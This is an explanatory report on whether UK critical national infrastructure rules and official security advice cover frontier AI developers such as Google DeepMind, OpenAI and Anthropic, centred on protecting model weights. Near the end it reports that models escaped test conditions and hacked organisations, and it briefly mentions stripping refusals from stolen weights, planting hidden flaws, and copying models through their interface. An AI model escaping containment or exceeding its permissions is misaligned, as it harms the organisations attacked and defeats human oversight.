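# UK critical national infrastructure rules and frontier AI developers

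## AI developers in London and the government bodies concerned with their security

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and two American rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, have research offices there. Britain has no statute in force that deals specifically with the security of such companies, but it has laws, policies and official advice to protect critical national infrastructure (CNI), roughly the assets and services whose loss would seriously harm the country. Government agencies also help private firms keep out spies and hackers. The CNI rules were developed around power stations, hospitals and telephone networks, which AI developers do not closely resemble.

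### Model weights

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out roughly random. During training, the developer feeds the model text, measures how far its prediction of the next word is from the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The result is a set of files, and anyone who loads them onto suitable machines can run the model.

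A model's weight files can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and almost nothing to copy. Developers do not publish the size of their best models, but a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a single portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in about four and a half hours.

A foreign state has several reasons to want such a copy. It gets the model's capability without needing the research staff or the training run. It can retrain the copy to remove the refusals, which takes a tiny fraction of the original effort. It can also study the copy at leisure for weaknesses in the model that the developer's customers use. The developer cannot take the copy back, and may not know of the theft because the original files are still in place.

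Stolen model weights have limited value. Running a large model for many users takes many chips, and the model soon becomes outdated because developers release successors within months. Research code and training methods may keep their value for longer, and an employee can memorise some of them and leave. "Protecting the weights" is therefore shorthand for protecting the code and methods too, though the weights are the part that an intruder can steal in full.

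Security engineers call the theft of a model's weights a loss of confidentiality, an outage a loss of availability, and tampering, such as planting a hidden flaw in a model, a loss of integrity. Theft and outages can happen independently. A spy could copy the weights of Gemini, Google's main family of models, without interrupting anyone's work, while a flood in a data centre may cut off millions of users and leak nothing. The distinction matters in law because infrastructure rules mostly grew out of the fear that essential services would stop. Under a rule that measures harm by hours of lost service and numbers of affected users, the theft of a model may not count at all.

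### The three companies in London

Google DeepMind began as DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its Californian AI research group, in 2023. The British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is ultimately owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent, and employs well over a thousand people in Britain. They do core research, help build the Gemini models, and work on scientific projects such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind is the natural test case for British rules because its management and much of its research are in London.

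OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened its London office in 2023, its first outside the United States. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, opened one there the same year. Both operate in Britain through subsidiaries of their American parents, OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic PBC, which are public benefit corporations (PBCs), companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Their London staffs number in the hundreds and work on research, engineering, sales and policy. Both companies announced London expansions in 2026.

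Where a developer's staff work is a poor guide to where its model weights are stored. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design in its own data centres. OpenAI rents computing capacity from Microsoft and several other suppliers, and Anthropic rents it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the three discloses which sites hold its weights, which staff can access them, or how many copies exist. Withholding these details is sensible because they would help a thief, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the weights of a company's best model are in Britain on a given day.

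A model can run only on machines that hold a copy of its weights in memory. Google Cloud has offered British customers processing inside the UK for some Gemini models, so copies of those models' weights must have been in the country. A promise of "data residency" alone is much weaker evidence of this, because it may cover only where the supplier stores a customer's documents.

The location of the servers may matter less for theft than the location of the credentials. A researcher in King's Cross, the London district where Google DeepMind has its offices, might have permission to open files stored in Oregon, and an attacker who takes over that researcher's account gets the same permission. Server location may matter more for an outage. Closing the London office for a week would delay research, but customers of the models would probably notice nothing.

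### The official bodies

Five public bodies come up repeatedly in what follows, and only two of them can fine anybody.

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is part of MI5, the domestic security service. It advises organisations on physical security, on vetting and managing staff, and on approaches from foreign intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on the security of their computer systems. It also takes reports of cyber incidents and helps victims recover. Neither body is a regulator, and a company can decline their advice.

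The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and flawed safeguards, with the developers' agreement. It focuses mainly on what the models can do, rather than on whether their developers are secure against a hostile state. It has no power to inspect the developers' buildings or networks.

The Information Commission, which succeeded the Information Commissioner's Office, regulates data protection. It also supervises cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, the UK's cross-sector cyber security law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the security duties of telecoms companies and oversees some internet infrastructure under the NIS Regulations. Both can impose penalties, but only on companies in the categories they regulate.

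These two are among 12 regulators, each responsible for its own sector, and none of those sectors is AI development. In a Lords debate in July 2026, Lord Birt, a former director general of the BBC, called it "frankly, preposterous" to expect all 12 to keep up with the field and proposed a single office for cyber resilience, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK cabinet changes ‘could disrupt cyber security legislation’*. Stuart Davey, a lawyer at the firm, replied that the sector regulators had spent eight years building teams that understand their industries, and that a single authority might be overwhelmed by notifications. Davey's point has some force for electricity or water, but less for frontier AI, because no regulator has spent eight years building a team that understands it.

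### The reorganisation of July 2026

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held most of the relevant policy, covering AI, AISI, telecoms and cyber security regulation. Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and broke up the department within days. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026), published on 21 July, described the change as a merger with the business department and left open where the Government Digital Service would go. The Cabinet Office's official account, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published a day later, shows that the business department was renamed and took only the science brief, while the rest of DSIT went elsewhere.

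| Function | Before July 2026 | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and AI in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government | Cabinet Office |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |
| Telecoms | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Cabinet Office |
| Cyber security policy | DSIT | DCMS | Pinsent Masons |
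| Screening of foreign investment for security risks | Cabinet Office | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Cabinet Office |
| Security vetting of individuals | Cabinet Office | OneGov Delivery Agency, an arm's-length part of the Cabinet Office family | Cabinet Office |

The evidence for the cyber security row is weaker than for the others. The transfer to DCMS comes from Pinsent Masons' report, and the official fact sheet does not mention cyber security. The fact sheet does not mention NPSA or the NCSC either. NPSA remains part of MI5, which answers to the Home Secretary, and the NCSC remains part of GCHQ, which answers to the Foreign Secretary.

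*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that initial expert reaction was divided. Responsibility for the security of AI developers is now awkwardly split between departments. The officials who know most about frontier models now work for the Cabinet Office, those who write cyber security law work for DCMS, and the business department handles foreign takeovers of AI companies. At least two of these departments would have to agree on any proposed security duty for Google DeepMind, and they would also need the intelligence agencies' advice.

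Critics at the time worried mainly about delay. James Morris, who heads the cyber think tank CSBR, warned that the reshuffle could stall the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which amends and extends the NIS Regulations. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons pointed to consultations due over the summer and to an implementation timetable that already ran into 2029. The Bill did not stall in Parliament and was in its last stages there by early December 2026. The worry about lost focus is harder to test, and it could still prove justified during implementation.

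### The official view of the threat

Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, gave his annual account of threats to the UK on 13 October 2026. According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in a decade, and the agency was putting more resources into countering them than it did during the Cold War. Its work on hostile states had grown to about the same size as its work on terrorism. The caseload depends partly on what MI5 chooses to investigate, so the increase is not a direct measure of hostile activity, but McCallum said it was no "temporary blip".

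The MI5 chief named three states, including Russia and Iran. He called Russia "aggressor number one" and cited a cyber attack on Polish energy infrastructure and an attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany. Such methods mostly threaten availability. The month before, prosecutors in Britain had charged a man with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon, an allegation relevant here because the target was an industrial technology site. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) adds that the expulsion of Russian officials had pushed Moscow towards using volunteers and criminal proxies. Iran was also using criminals and had begun to aim at harder targets, such as military sites.

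In his speech, McCallum linked China to espionage, which threatens confidentiality. The fullest public evidence had come two weeks earlier, on 30 September, when MI5 issued an Espionage Alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 accused the institute of funding research to improve the spying technology of China's Ministry of State Security. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects that included AI and cyber security. MI5 accepted that many had acted in good faith, but said that anyone who carried on risked prosecution under the National Security Act 2023. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". It dismissed McCallum's speech in much the same terms, according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy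 rejects MI5 head‘s claims* (2026).

The alert concerns research funding at universities and describes no break-in. It shows an interest in British AI expertise, but not an attempt to obtain any company's model weights. The closest thing to a warning for AI laboratory staff came in June 2026, when the security agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese spies were using online job platforms to approach people with access to sensitive information. An engineer with access to a frontier model's weights fits that description well, though the agencies are not reported to have said so explicitly.

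McCallum's remarks on AI itself were largely about misuse. Attackers were using it for reconnaissance and propaganda, and his greatest fear was that terrorists would use it to make a biological weapon, which had not happened. He also called AI a risk in its own right. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", as quoted in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026), and the intelligence agencies are working with AISI to stay ahead of those who would misuse the technology. The centre produces assessments, and its announced role does not include guarding laboratories.

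Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) that McCallum listed critical infrastructure and AI separately when he called for resilience. Much of British policy also treats them separately.

The NCSC managed more than 200 cyber incidents affecting CNI "and its supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. The headline overstates the finding, since the NCSC manages only some of the attacks that occur, presumably the more serious ones. The total has no separate count for AI developers, so it does not show how often they are attacked or whether any of them are included.

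### How a developer could come under a duty

A company may protect its weights well because it wants to. A legal duty to do so would have to arrive by one of these routes:

- **Designation.** A minister or regulator names a particular company or service as critical, and obligations follow from the naming.
- **Regulation.** The company's business fits a category defined in law, such as cloud computing, and the duties of that category apply without anyone singling it out.
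- **Contract.** A government customer makes security a condition of the work, which can include clearance for the site and the staff.
- **Direction.** A minister orders a company to do something, or to stop, on grounds of national security.
- **Foreign law.** The American government binds the parent company, and the parent's rules then govern the London office.

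## What counts as critical national infrastructure

A British minister can designate an industry as critical national infrastructure without new legislation. Companies in that industry then get more government help, but designation alone does not oblige them to do anything.

### The definition

The government's definition sits among the frequently asked questions on a web page, NPSA's *Contact Us*. To qualify, something must be a critical element of infrastructure, which can be an asset, facility, system, network or process, or the essential workers who run it. Its "loss or compromise" must also be capable of causing at least one of these harms:

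- (a) a "major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services", taking into account significant economic or social effects, and including services whose corruption could cost many lives;
- (b) a "significant impact on national security, national defence, or the functioning of the state".

The two limbs are joined by "and/or", so either is enough.

This test is set out in policy rather than statute, so a British company that wonders whether it is CNI has to ask a government department. A footnote in the UK government's Resilience Action Plan (July 2025) refers readers to NPSA's website for the definition, and the plan says all four UK nations use it. The wording dates back to at least 2016, when it appeared in the government's *Sector Security and Resilience Plans*. Australia wrote its sectors and classes of asset into the Security of Critical Infrastructure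 Act 2018, according to Critical 5's *Adapting to Evolving Threats*, a joint paper by five allied governments. An Australian company can therefore look up whether the law covers it.

NPSA adds that some sites, such as civil nuclear and chemical ones, count as CNI because they could endanger the public, even though no essential service depends on them.

### Thirteen sectors and their departments

At least one lead government department is responsible for each CNI sector's security and resilience. The table draws on the Cabinet Office's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019) and its written evidence to a Commons committee in November 2023, and takes account of the July 2026 reorganisation. Departments have merged and split several times since 2019, so the older entries may be out of date.

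| Sector | Lead department | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Business department | 2019 |
| Civil nuclear | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | 2023 |
| Communications, including data centres | DSIT until July 2026; DCMS now has telecoms | 2026 |
| Defence | Ministry of Defence | 2019 |
| Emergency services | Home Office, with the health and transport departments | 2019 |
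| Energy | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | 2023 |
| Finance | Treasury | 2023 |
| Food | Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | 2019 |
| Government | Cabinet Office | 2019 |
| Health | Department of Health and Social Care | 2019 |
| Space | Business department | 2019 |
| Transport | Department for Transport | 2019 |
| Water | Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | 2019 |

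DSIT's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024) places data infrastructure under existing arrangements "as a sub-sector of Communications". This is the ministerial statement that made the designation, so it is the best authority, but other sources treat data centres as a sector of their own. NPSA says on its page that there are 13 sectors but lists 14, with data centres as a separate entry. *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls them the fourteenth.

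Later official sources are consistent with the statement. The Resilience Action Plan gave the number of sectors as 13 in July 2025. In June 2026 Margaret Read, an official in the Treasury's infrastructure unit, gave the Lords National Resilience Committee the same 13 and said that communications included data centres (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The list therefore did not change in 2025, and there is no sign of a change in 2026. Some of the confusion may come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make data infrastructure a separate sector under the NIS Regulations, whose list of sectors is set in law and is distinct from this one.

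Data centres probably moved to DCMS along with telecoms, though official confirmation is lacking.

### How a department identifies critical assets

Belonging to a sector does not make a company critical. A village pharmacy is part of the health sector, but the country would survive its closure. The lead department has to find the parts of its sector that meet the definition, and since about 2023 it has done so with a common method called the Criticalities Process. The NCSC's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* sets out five steps:

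1. Map the sector's essential functions.
2. Determine which systems provide each function.
3. Assess what the compromise of each system would do to the sector.
4. Identify the supporting systems and organisations, and the relationships between them.
5. Assess the effects on other sectors.

For example, a hospital's patient records system helps provide the function of emergency care. Officials would judge how badly care would suffer if the records became unavailable or wrong. They would then trace what the system needs to work, such as a data centre, a software supplier and a power connection. Finally, they would check who else relies on the same things. If the substation that powers the records system also supplies an airport, its failure would be a bigger problem than the health department could have seen alone.

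Officials enter the results in the CNI Knowledge Base, a database that displays infrastructure on a map or as a network of dependencies. Dan Jarvis reported in a written answer to Parliament, *National Security* (2025), that its roll-out across government was complete. The database covers "logical" systems as well as physical ones, so in principle it can include software services. Baroness Anderson told the Lords in *National Security* (2025) that lead departments also assess the risks to their CNI within the classified National Security Risk Assessment.

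The Cabinet Office checks this work by sending departments a set of structured questions, which lets it compare sectors. The weakness of this exercise, which it calls "self-assurance", is that the department responsible for a sector also reports on how secure that sector is.

Only officials with the right clearance can see the Knowledge Base. Polly Copeman, of the threat intelligence company Open Horizon, told the Lords committee that it was for government only, and said she would support a risk register that infrastructure operators could use too. Operators deal with their lead department, and NPSA tells any organisation that thinks it may be responsible for CNI to approach that department. There is no public register of assets. The secrecy is easy to justify, because a database showing which single power connection would disable a hospital and an airport would help attackers choose targets.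 But outsiders therefore cannot rule out that officials have already recorded a Google DeepMind site or system in it.

### What the status brings

CNI operators are among NPSA's core customers. The NCSC gives them technical advice and threat intelligence, helps them rehearse for attacks, and manages the national response when a serious incident hits them. Both agencies also bring companies together in trusted groups to share information.

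CNI status can affect who keeps power in an emergency. In autumn 2022 the government drew up plans for rolling blackouts in case gas ran short. CNI sectors such as telecoms would have been exempt, but data centres would not, according to The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its 'Critical National Infrastructure'*. A telephone network could have kept its own power and still failed because the data centres it relied on had lost theirs. The winter was mild, and the blackouts did not happen.

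CNI status does not bring a legal duty or a regulator with it. Electricity and telecoms companies' binding security duties come from separate legislation for their industries. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2023 that cyber regulation did not yet cover every private operator of CNI. In the Resilience Action Plan, the government conceded that outside the heavily regulated sectors it had "few legislative means" to step in quickly against the will of a company whose behaviour might cause an emergency.

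Ministers promised to consider new powers in a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergencies. A year later they had launched a call for views, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The Cabinet Office was also preparing to pilot an index of cyber resilience across CNI, and Read told the Lords committee that officials would finish mapping the resilience standards for every sector by the end of 2026. These projects should show the government where infrastructure is weak, but they would not give it the power to make owners fix the problems.

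### The data centre precedent

Data centres are the most recent addition to CNI and the closest precedent for AI. When DSIT consulted on the industry in December 2023, it asked about CNI status and regulation separately. The government granted CNI status first because doing so needed only an announcement. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, announced the designation in a written statement to the Commons on 12 September 2024, and it took effect that day.

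Bryant's main reason was that essential services depend on data centres and cloud computing, and that technologies such as AI would increase the need for both. Floods and heatwaves could shut data centres down. He also argued that the data they hold is valuable and attracts attackers, so the concern was theft as much as interruption.

The UK government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, cited that summer's CrowdStrike incident, which affected 60% of GP practices. This is a poor example because a faulty software update caused the incident, not a data centre failure. The government's later policy paper, *Data centres*, gives a much better one. In the heatwave of July 2022, two data centres serving an NHS trust failed, most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust had to spend £1.4 million on technology it had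 not planned to buy.

Operators gained a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the NCSC and other security agencies, and help coordinating emergency services during an incident. The government also claimed that the status would deter cyber criminals, but did not answer when The Record asked how. Industry representatives told the outlet that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an immediate change.

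Some data centres, including ones that handled government or defence data, had CNI status as individual sites before the sector was designated in 2024, so a site can qualify even if its industry has not. The press release stated that the designation covered cloud operators and named Microsoft, Amazon and Google as examples. Google's cloud business has therefore been part of British CNI since 2024, but the release did not mention Google DeepMind or AI research.

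By December 2026, more than two years after the designation, CNI status had not brought the data centre industry any legal duties. According to the policy paper, in March 2026 there were still "no minimum requirements" for the cyber security or resilience of data centres. The Bill would introduce them for sites above a certain size, with Ofcom as regulator, but only after Royal Assent and further regulations.

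### What ministers have said about AI companies

The government has not publicly named AI developers as CNI. Ministers have had chances to do so but have talked about data centres instead. In October 2025, an MP asked whether OpenAI's UK data storage facilities would face routine security audits. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, pointed to the CNI status of data centres and to the coming Bill in a written answer, *OpenAI* (2025). Another MP asked whether large-scale AI and data centre infrastructure was of strategic national importance, and Narayan again replied about data centres in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026).

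Elsewhere the UK government has treated AI companies as partners or as a source of risk. In April 2026 it called on leading AI companies to help it build cyber defences. The Cabinet Office's progress report that July discussed AI among the country's longer-term challenges, with deepfakes and the effect on jobs as examples.

The list is still open to additions. The Cabinet Office told MPs in 2023 that it was looking for new CNI created by digitalisation and new technologies. When the chair of the Lords committee asked in June 2026 what should be CNI but was not, none of the three witnesses proposed AI or anything else in reply.

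### The first limb: dependence on models

A developer could meet the first limb if essential services relied on its models. In June 2026 a member of the Lords suggested that government dependence on American companies in health, education and security was creating a "critical vulnerability", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister defended the work of AISI and spoke of building British strength in key parts of AI.

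Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a fuller version of the argument in calling for the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argued that AI is already built into public and private services, and that one attack could spread through several industries. The group defines the AI sector to include data centres and specialised hardware. Britain already counts data centres as CNI, so only part of the argument applies to the companies that make the models.

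Wide use of a model does not show that services depend on it. Doctors who use one to draft letters can write the letters themselves if it goes down for a day. But if a hospital uses a model to sort emergency calls and has reassigned the staff who used to do it, the same outage could kill people. Whether the first limb is met depends on how many British services are in the hospital's position. There is no good public evidence on that number, though it has probably grown as organisations hand whole tasks to AI.

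This limb covers the integrity of services as well as their availability. If someone tampered with a model, it might give many hospitals slightly wrong advice on drug doses at once. That could do more damage than a day-long outage, because the hospitals would not know to stop using the model.

Customers can replace one AI model with another over a few weeks, but much less easily over an afternoon. A hospital that loses access to Gemini could turn to Claude or ChatGPT, but it would need a contract with the new supplier, and would have to test the new model and adapt the software around it. If thousands of customers switched at once, the remaining suppliers might not have enough chips to serve them.

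Ten operators earn 80% of the data centre industry's revenue, and a customer can move from one to another with some effort. The government still designated the industry as critical national infrastructure. Customers' ability to switch providers is a decent argument against singling out one AI developer, but a weak one against designating all of them.

Another reply is that a developer is only a supplier to infrastructure. On this view, a hospital is critical and the AI company is one of its vendors, like the firm that sells it software. The fourth step of the Criticalities Process identifies supporting organisations, and officials can record a supplier there without treating its whole industry as CNI. Financial regulators are gaining oversight of banks' most important suppliers on similar reasoning, and the Bill has its own category of critical suppliers.

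But data centres and cloud companies are suppliers too, and ministers gave them CNI status once enough other services relied on them. So although AI developers are probably outside CNI now, being suppliers is not a reason to keep them outside it.

### The second limb: theft without an outage

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Google DeepMind's best model, hospitals would keep running as normal, so the theft would be hard to fit under the first limb of the definition, which concerns essential services. The second limb does not mention services, and "compromise", in ordinary security usage, includes secret copying. The theft could plausibly have a significant effect on national security if it gave a hostile state a model able to find unknown flaws in British software or help design weapons.

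Existing practice gives this reading some support. Bryant counted the value of data to attackers among his reasons for designating data centres. NPSA's remark about chemical and nuclear sites shows that officials already protect some sites because of the harm they could do, whether or not anyone relies on them. Still, the argument rests on the wording, and the government does not appear to have publicly applied the second limb to the theft of a model.

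The main objection is that a model in a laboratory may not be infrastructure. NPSA describes national infrastructure as the systems that a country needs to function and that daily life depends on. An unreleased model looks more like a secret weapon design or an unpatented drug. Britain has other ways to protect such things, including classification, export controls and official advice. Defence is on the CNI list, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because most defence sites serve the state directly and an AI laboratory mostly serves private customers.

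The size of the harm from theft is also uncertain. A state would gain little by stealing a model if it could download a nearly equal one for free, and stolen weights soon go out of date. This makes it awkward to designate a particular set of weights, but it is less of a problem for designating the developer, which will usually have a newer model worth stealing. Replaceability does not reduce the harm from theft much either, because switching to a rival model would keep a hospital working but would not recover the stolen copy.

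If a model's weights are stored in Oregon, it is also not obvious which British asset a minister would be designating. But the definition includes essential workers, systems and processes, so the researchers in King's Cross and the accounts that give them access to the weights could qualify. This argument is strongest for Google DeepMind, because it is run from London. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depends on what their London staff can access.

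On balance, the second limb gives the better case for treating a frontier developer as CNI today, but the Criticalities Process suits the first. It starts from essential functions and works outwards to whatever supports them. Officials who follow it should identify an AI developer once a hospital or a bank cannot manage without its model, but they could easily miss a developer whose loss of secrets would hurt the country without interrupting any essential function.

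No lead department is responsible for considering whether AI developers count as CNI, because AI is not a CNI sector. The Cabinet Office is the obvious candidate, since it already coordinated CNI policy across government before it took over AI strategy and AISI. It could propose AI developers as a fourteenth sector or put them in the communications sector alongside data centres, and a minister could announce the change in a written statement.

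## Official security advice to AI companies

Frontier developers with no infrastructure status and no specific legal duty still get plenty of official advice. NPSA and the NCSC advise technology companies on how to keep spies out, a government code of practice explicitly covers model weights, and AISI tests new models by agreement with their developers. The advice is mostly sensible, but no public body checks whether developers follow it, and little of it deals with a hostile state that wants a particular company's weights.

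### Advice for start-ups, applied to a laboratory

NPSA's *Secure Innovation* (2023), a booklet written with the NCSC, advises the founders of technology start-ups on protecting their companies from foreign states, competitors and criminals. Some of the advice is very basic, such as turning on the firewall and changing default passwords. Britain's closest intelligence partners, including the United States, later joined a shared version of the campaign, according to a page also titled *Secure Innovation* from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The booklet does not mention model weights, so an AI laboratory has to work out for itself how each piece of advice applies to them.

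NPSA recommends a security lead at board level. At an AI lab, that person would need the authority to delay a training run or a product launch if the model weights were not secure, which is hard to grant when rivals release new models every few months. Google DeepMind also faces the problem that whoever is responsible for security in King's Cross may not control Google's data centres.

The next step is to identify the assets that the business could not survive losing, put barriers around each, and give access only to trusted people who need it. For a laboratory, those assets are the weights, the partly trained copies saved during training, the research code and the training methods. Most researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to copy its files. A laboratory can also cap the traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights, which gives the security team far more time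 to notice a theft. A two-terabyte model would take about eighteen and a half days to copy out at 10 megabits per second, compared with about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second.

NPSA also advises companies to take regular backups and keep them separate from the main system. This protects well against ransomware or a fire, but every backup of a model's weights is another copy that could be stolen, so a laboratory worried about theft wants as few copies as it can safely manage.

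The booklet recommends that companies check who their partners are, decide what to share with them, and write protections into the contract. Its advice on investors matters little to a company that Alphabet owns outright, but all three developers have suppliers and contractors. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog by the commentator attacksurfaceai, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Using a model without permission is much less serious than having its weights, but the incident shows why contractors' accounts need the same care as employees' accounts.

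NPSA suggests considering and reducing the risks of each trip staff take. A researcher going abroad could carry a laptop with no access to the weights. NPSA also says a foreign country's national security laws may let its government obtain data stored there. It does not name any countries, but the point applies to the United States as much as to any other country.

The advice on recruitment is probably the most useful part for a frontier developer. NPSA recommends assessing the risk of each role and making deeper checks for the riskier ones, including on finances, criminal records and employment history. Engineers who maintain the storage systems might then face closer scrutiny than a better-known scientist who never works with the stored files. NPSA also lists national security vetting, but only for people who need access to classified government material.

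Security checks need to continue after hiring. The booklet describes an employee of an American agrochemical company who allegedly discussed jobs with Chinese officials for two years, resigned, copied company secrets to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket to China. Police stopped him before he boarded. NPSA thinks that closer monitoring of travel, computer use and memory cards could have identified him earlier. It also advises managers to watch for conflicts at work and respond supportively, since a resentful employee is a greater risk. These measures would not detect an engineer who takes only information they remember.

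The newer official help is also for small firms, and none of the three London developers is small. In July 2025 the UK government offered funded security reviews to up to 500 small and medium-sized companies in sectors including AI. NPSA does not appear to have published guidance specifically for frontier laboratories, though it may well advise them in private.

### The AI code of practice

The NCSC led work on the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, published in November 2023 and endorsed by 19 international partners. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. A summary by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) includes protecting models from "compromise, threat or loss". Critics objected at the time that the guidelines were not binding. According to TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*,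 Chris Hughes, an adviser at the security company Endor Labs, considered them a helpful source of good practice but criticised them for being only guidance.

DSIT built on these guidelines in its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which has 13 principles. Each provision uses either "shall", for a requirement, or "should", for a recommendation. The requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow the Code. The ones that bear most directly on the theft of a model are these:

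| Provision | Content | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4.2 | Developers put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential | Shall |
| 6.1 | Developers and operators review who has access, and secure models and training systems | Shall |
| 6.2 | Developers limit attacks through the interface that customers use | Shall |
| 6.3 | Developers keep development separate and give people only the access they need | Shall |
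| 6.5 | Developers and operators write and test an incident plan | Shall |
| 12.1 | Operators log what users and systems do | Shall |
| 12.2 | Operators analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches | Should |

Provision 5.4.2, a single sentence, is the only provision in the Code that mentions model weights. Its word "proportionate" is hard to interpret because the Code does not specify which attacker a developer should prepare for. A laboratory could claim to comply whether it had planned for ordinary criminals or for China's Ministry of State Security.

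Provision 6.2 covers theft by attackers who cannot reach a model's weights. They can send the model millions of questions through its public interface and train a second model on the answers, which copies some of the original's ability. The Code's example of a defence is a limit on how fast any one customer can use the model.

The Code requires companies to keep logs but only recommends reading them, so a company could record the theft of its own weights and fail to notice it while still meeting every "shall" provision in the table. The logging duty falls on operators, meaning organisations that deploy a model. A company that runs its own model counts as both developer and operator, but it is less clear whether the duty applies while a model is still in training. For that period, provision 2.3 does require developers to keep an audit trail covering the management of their models.

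The Code does not cover academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them. A commercial laboratory could not easily use that exclusion for an unreleased model, because under DSIT's guidance an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use is a developer within scope.

The Code covers cyber security but not staff vetting or the security of buildings, for which a developer has to go back to NPSA. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI covers cyber security, physical security and insider threats, according to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. The EU code also operates under a binding law, the AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

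### From a British code to a European standard

DSIT and the NCSC took the Code to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025 and announced it in a press release the next month (ETSI, 2026). The standard (ETSI, 2025) repeats the Code's sentence on model weights word for word as provision 5.2.1-4.2. It covers access control in clause 5.2.2 and monitoring in clause 5.4.2, which is easy to confuse with the British Code's provision 5.4.2 on model weights.

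National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). ETSI also has a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms. Being able to assess conformity is the most useful thing the standard adds to the Code, because a hospital or bank could write EN 304 223 into a contract and ask the supplier for evidence, and a future law could refer to it. But the standard is a baseline for every maker of AI systems, including firms with a dozen staff, and it keeps the Code's term "proportionate" without defining it.

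### What the agencies said in 2026

The agencies often spoke about frontier AI in 2026, but mainly as a source of attacks. Ministers wrote an open letter to businesses in April, after AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the ministers gave the same advice as for traditional attacks: boards should take security seriously, and companies should get the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate and use the NCSC's free guidance. AI developers can follow this advice too, but it is not about protecting a model.

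In May the British, American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the guidance covers agents used in critical infrastructure and defence.

The NCSC came closest to addressing the developers on 4 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their test conditions, reached the internet and hacked several organisations. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for "strong safeguards" and "real-time oversight" from the outset.

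Whitehouse was talking about misbehaving models rather than thieves, but the two problems overlap inside a laboratory. AI agents now write much of the developers' code, and an agent with permission to open the weight files is a kind of insider. Employment checks will not screen it, and NPSA assumes in its booklet that insiders are people.

### The agreements with the three developers

The government signed a memorandum of understanding with each developer in 2025. All three documents are voluntary and not legally binding.

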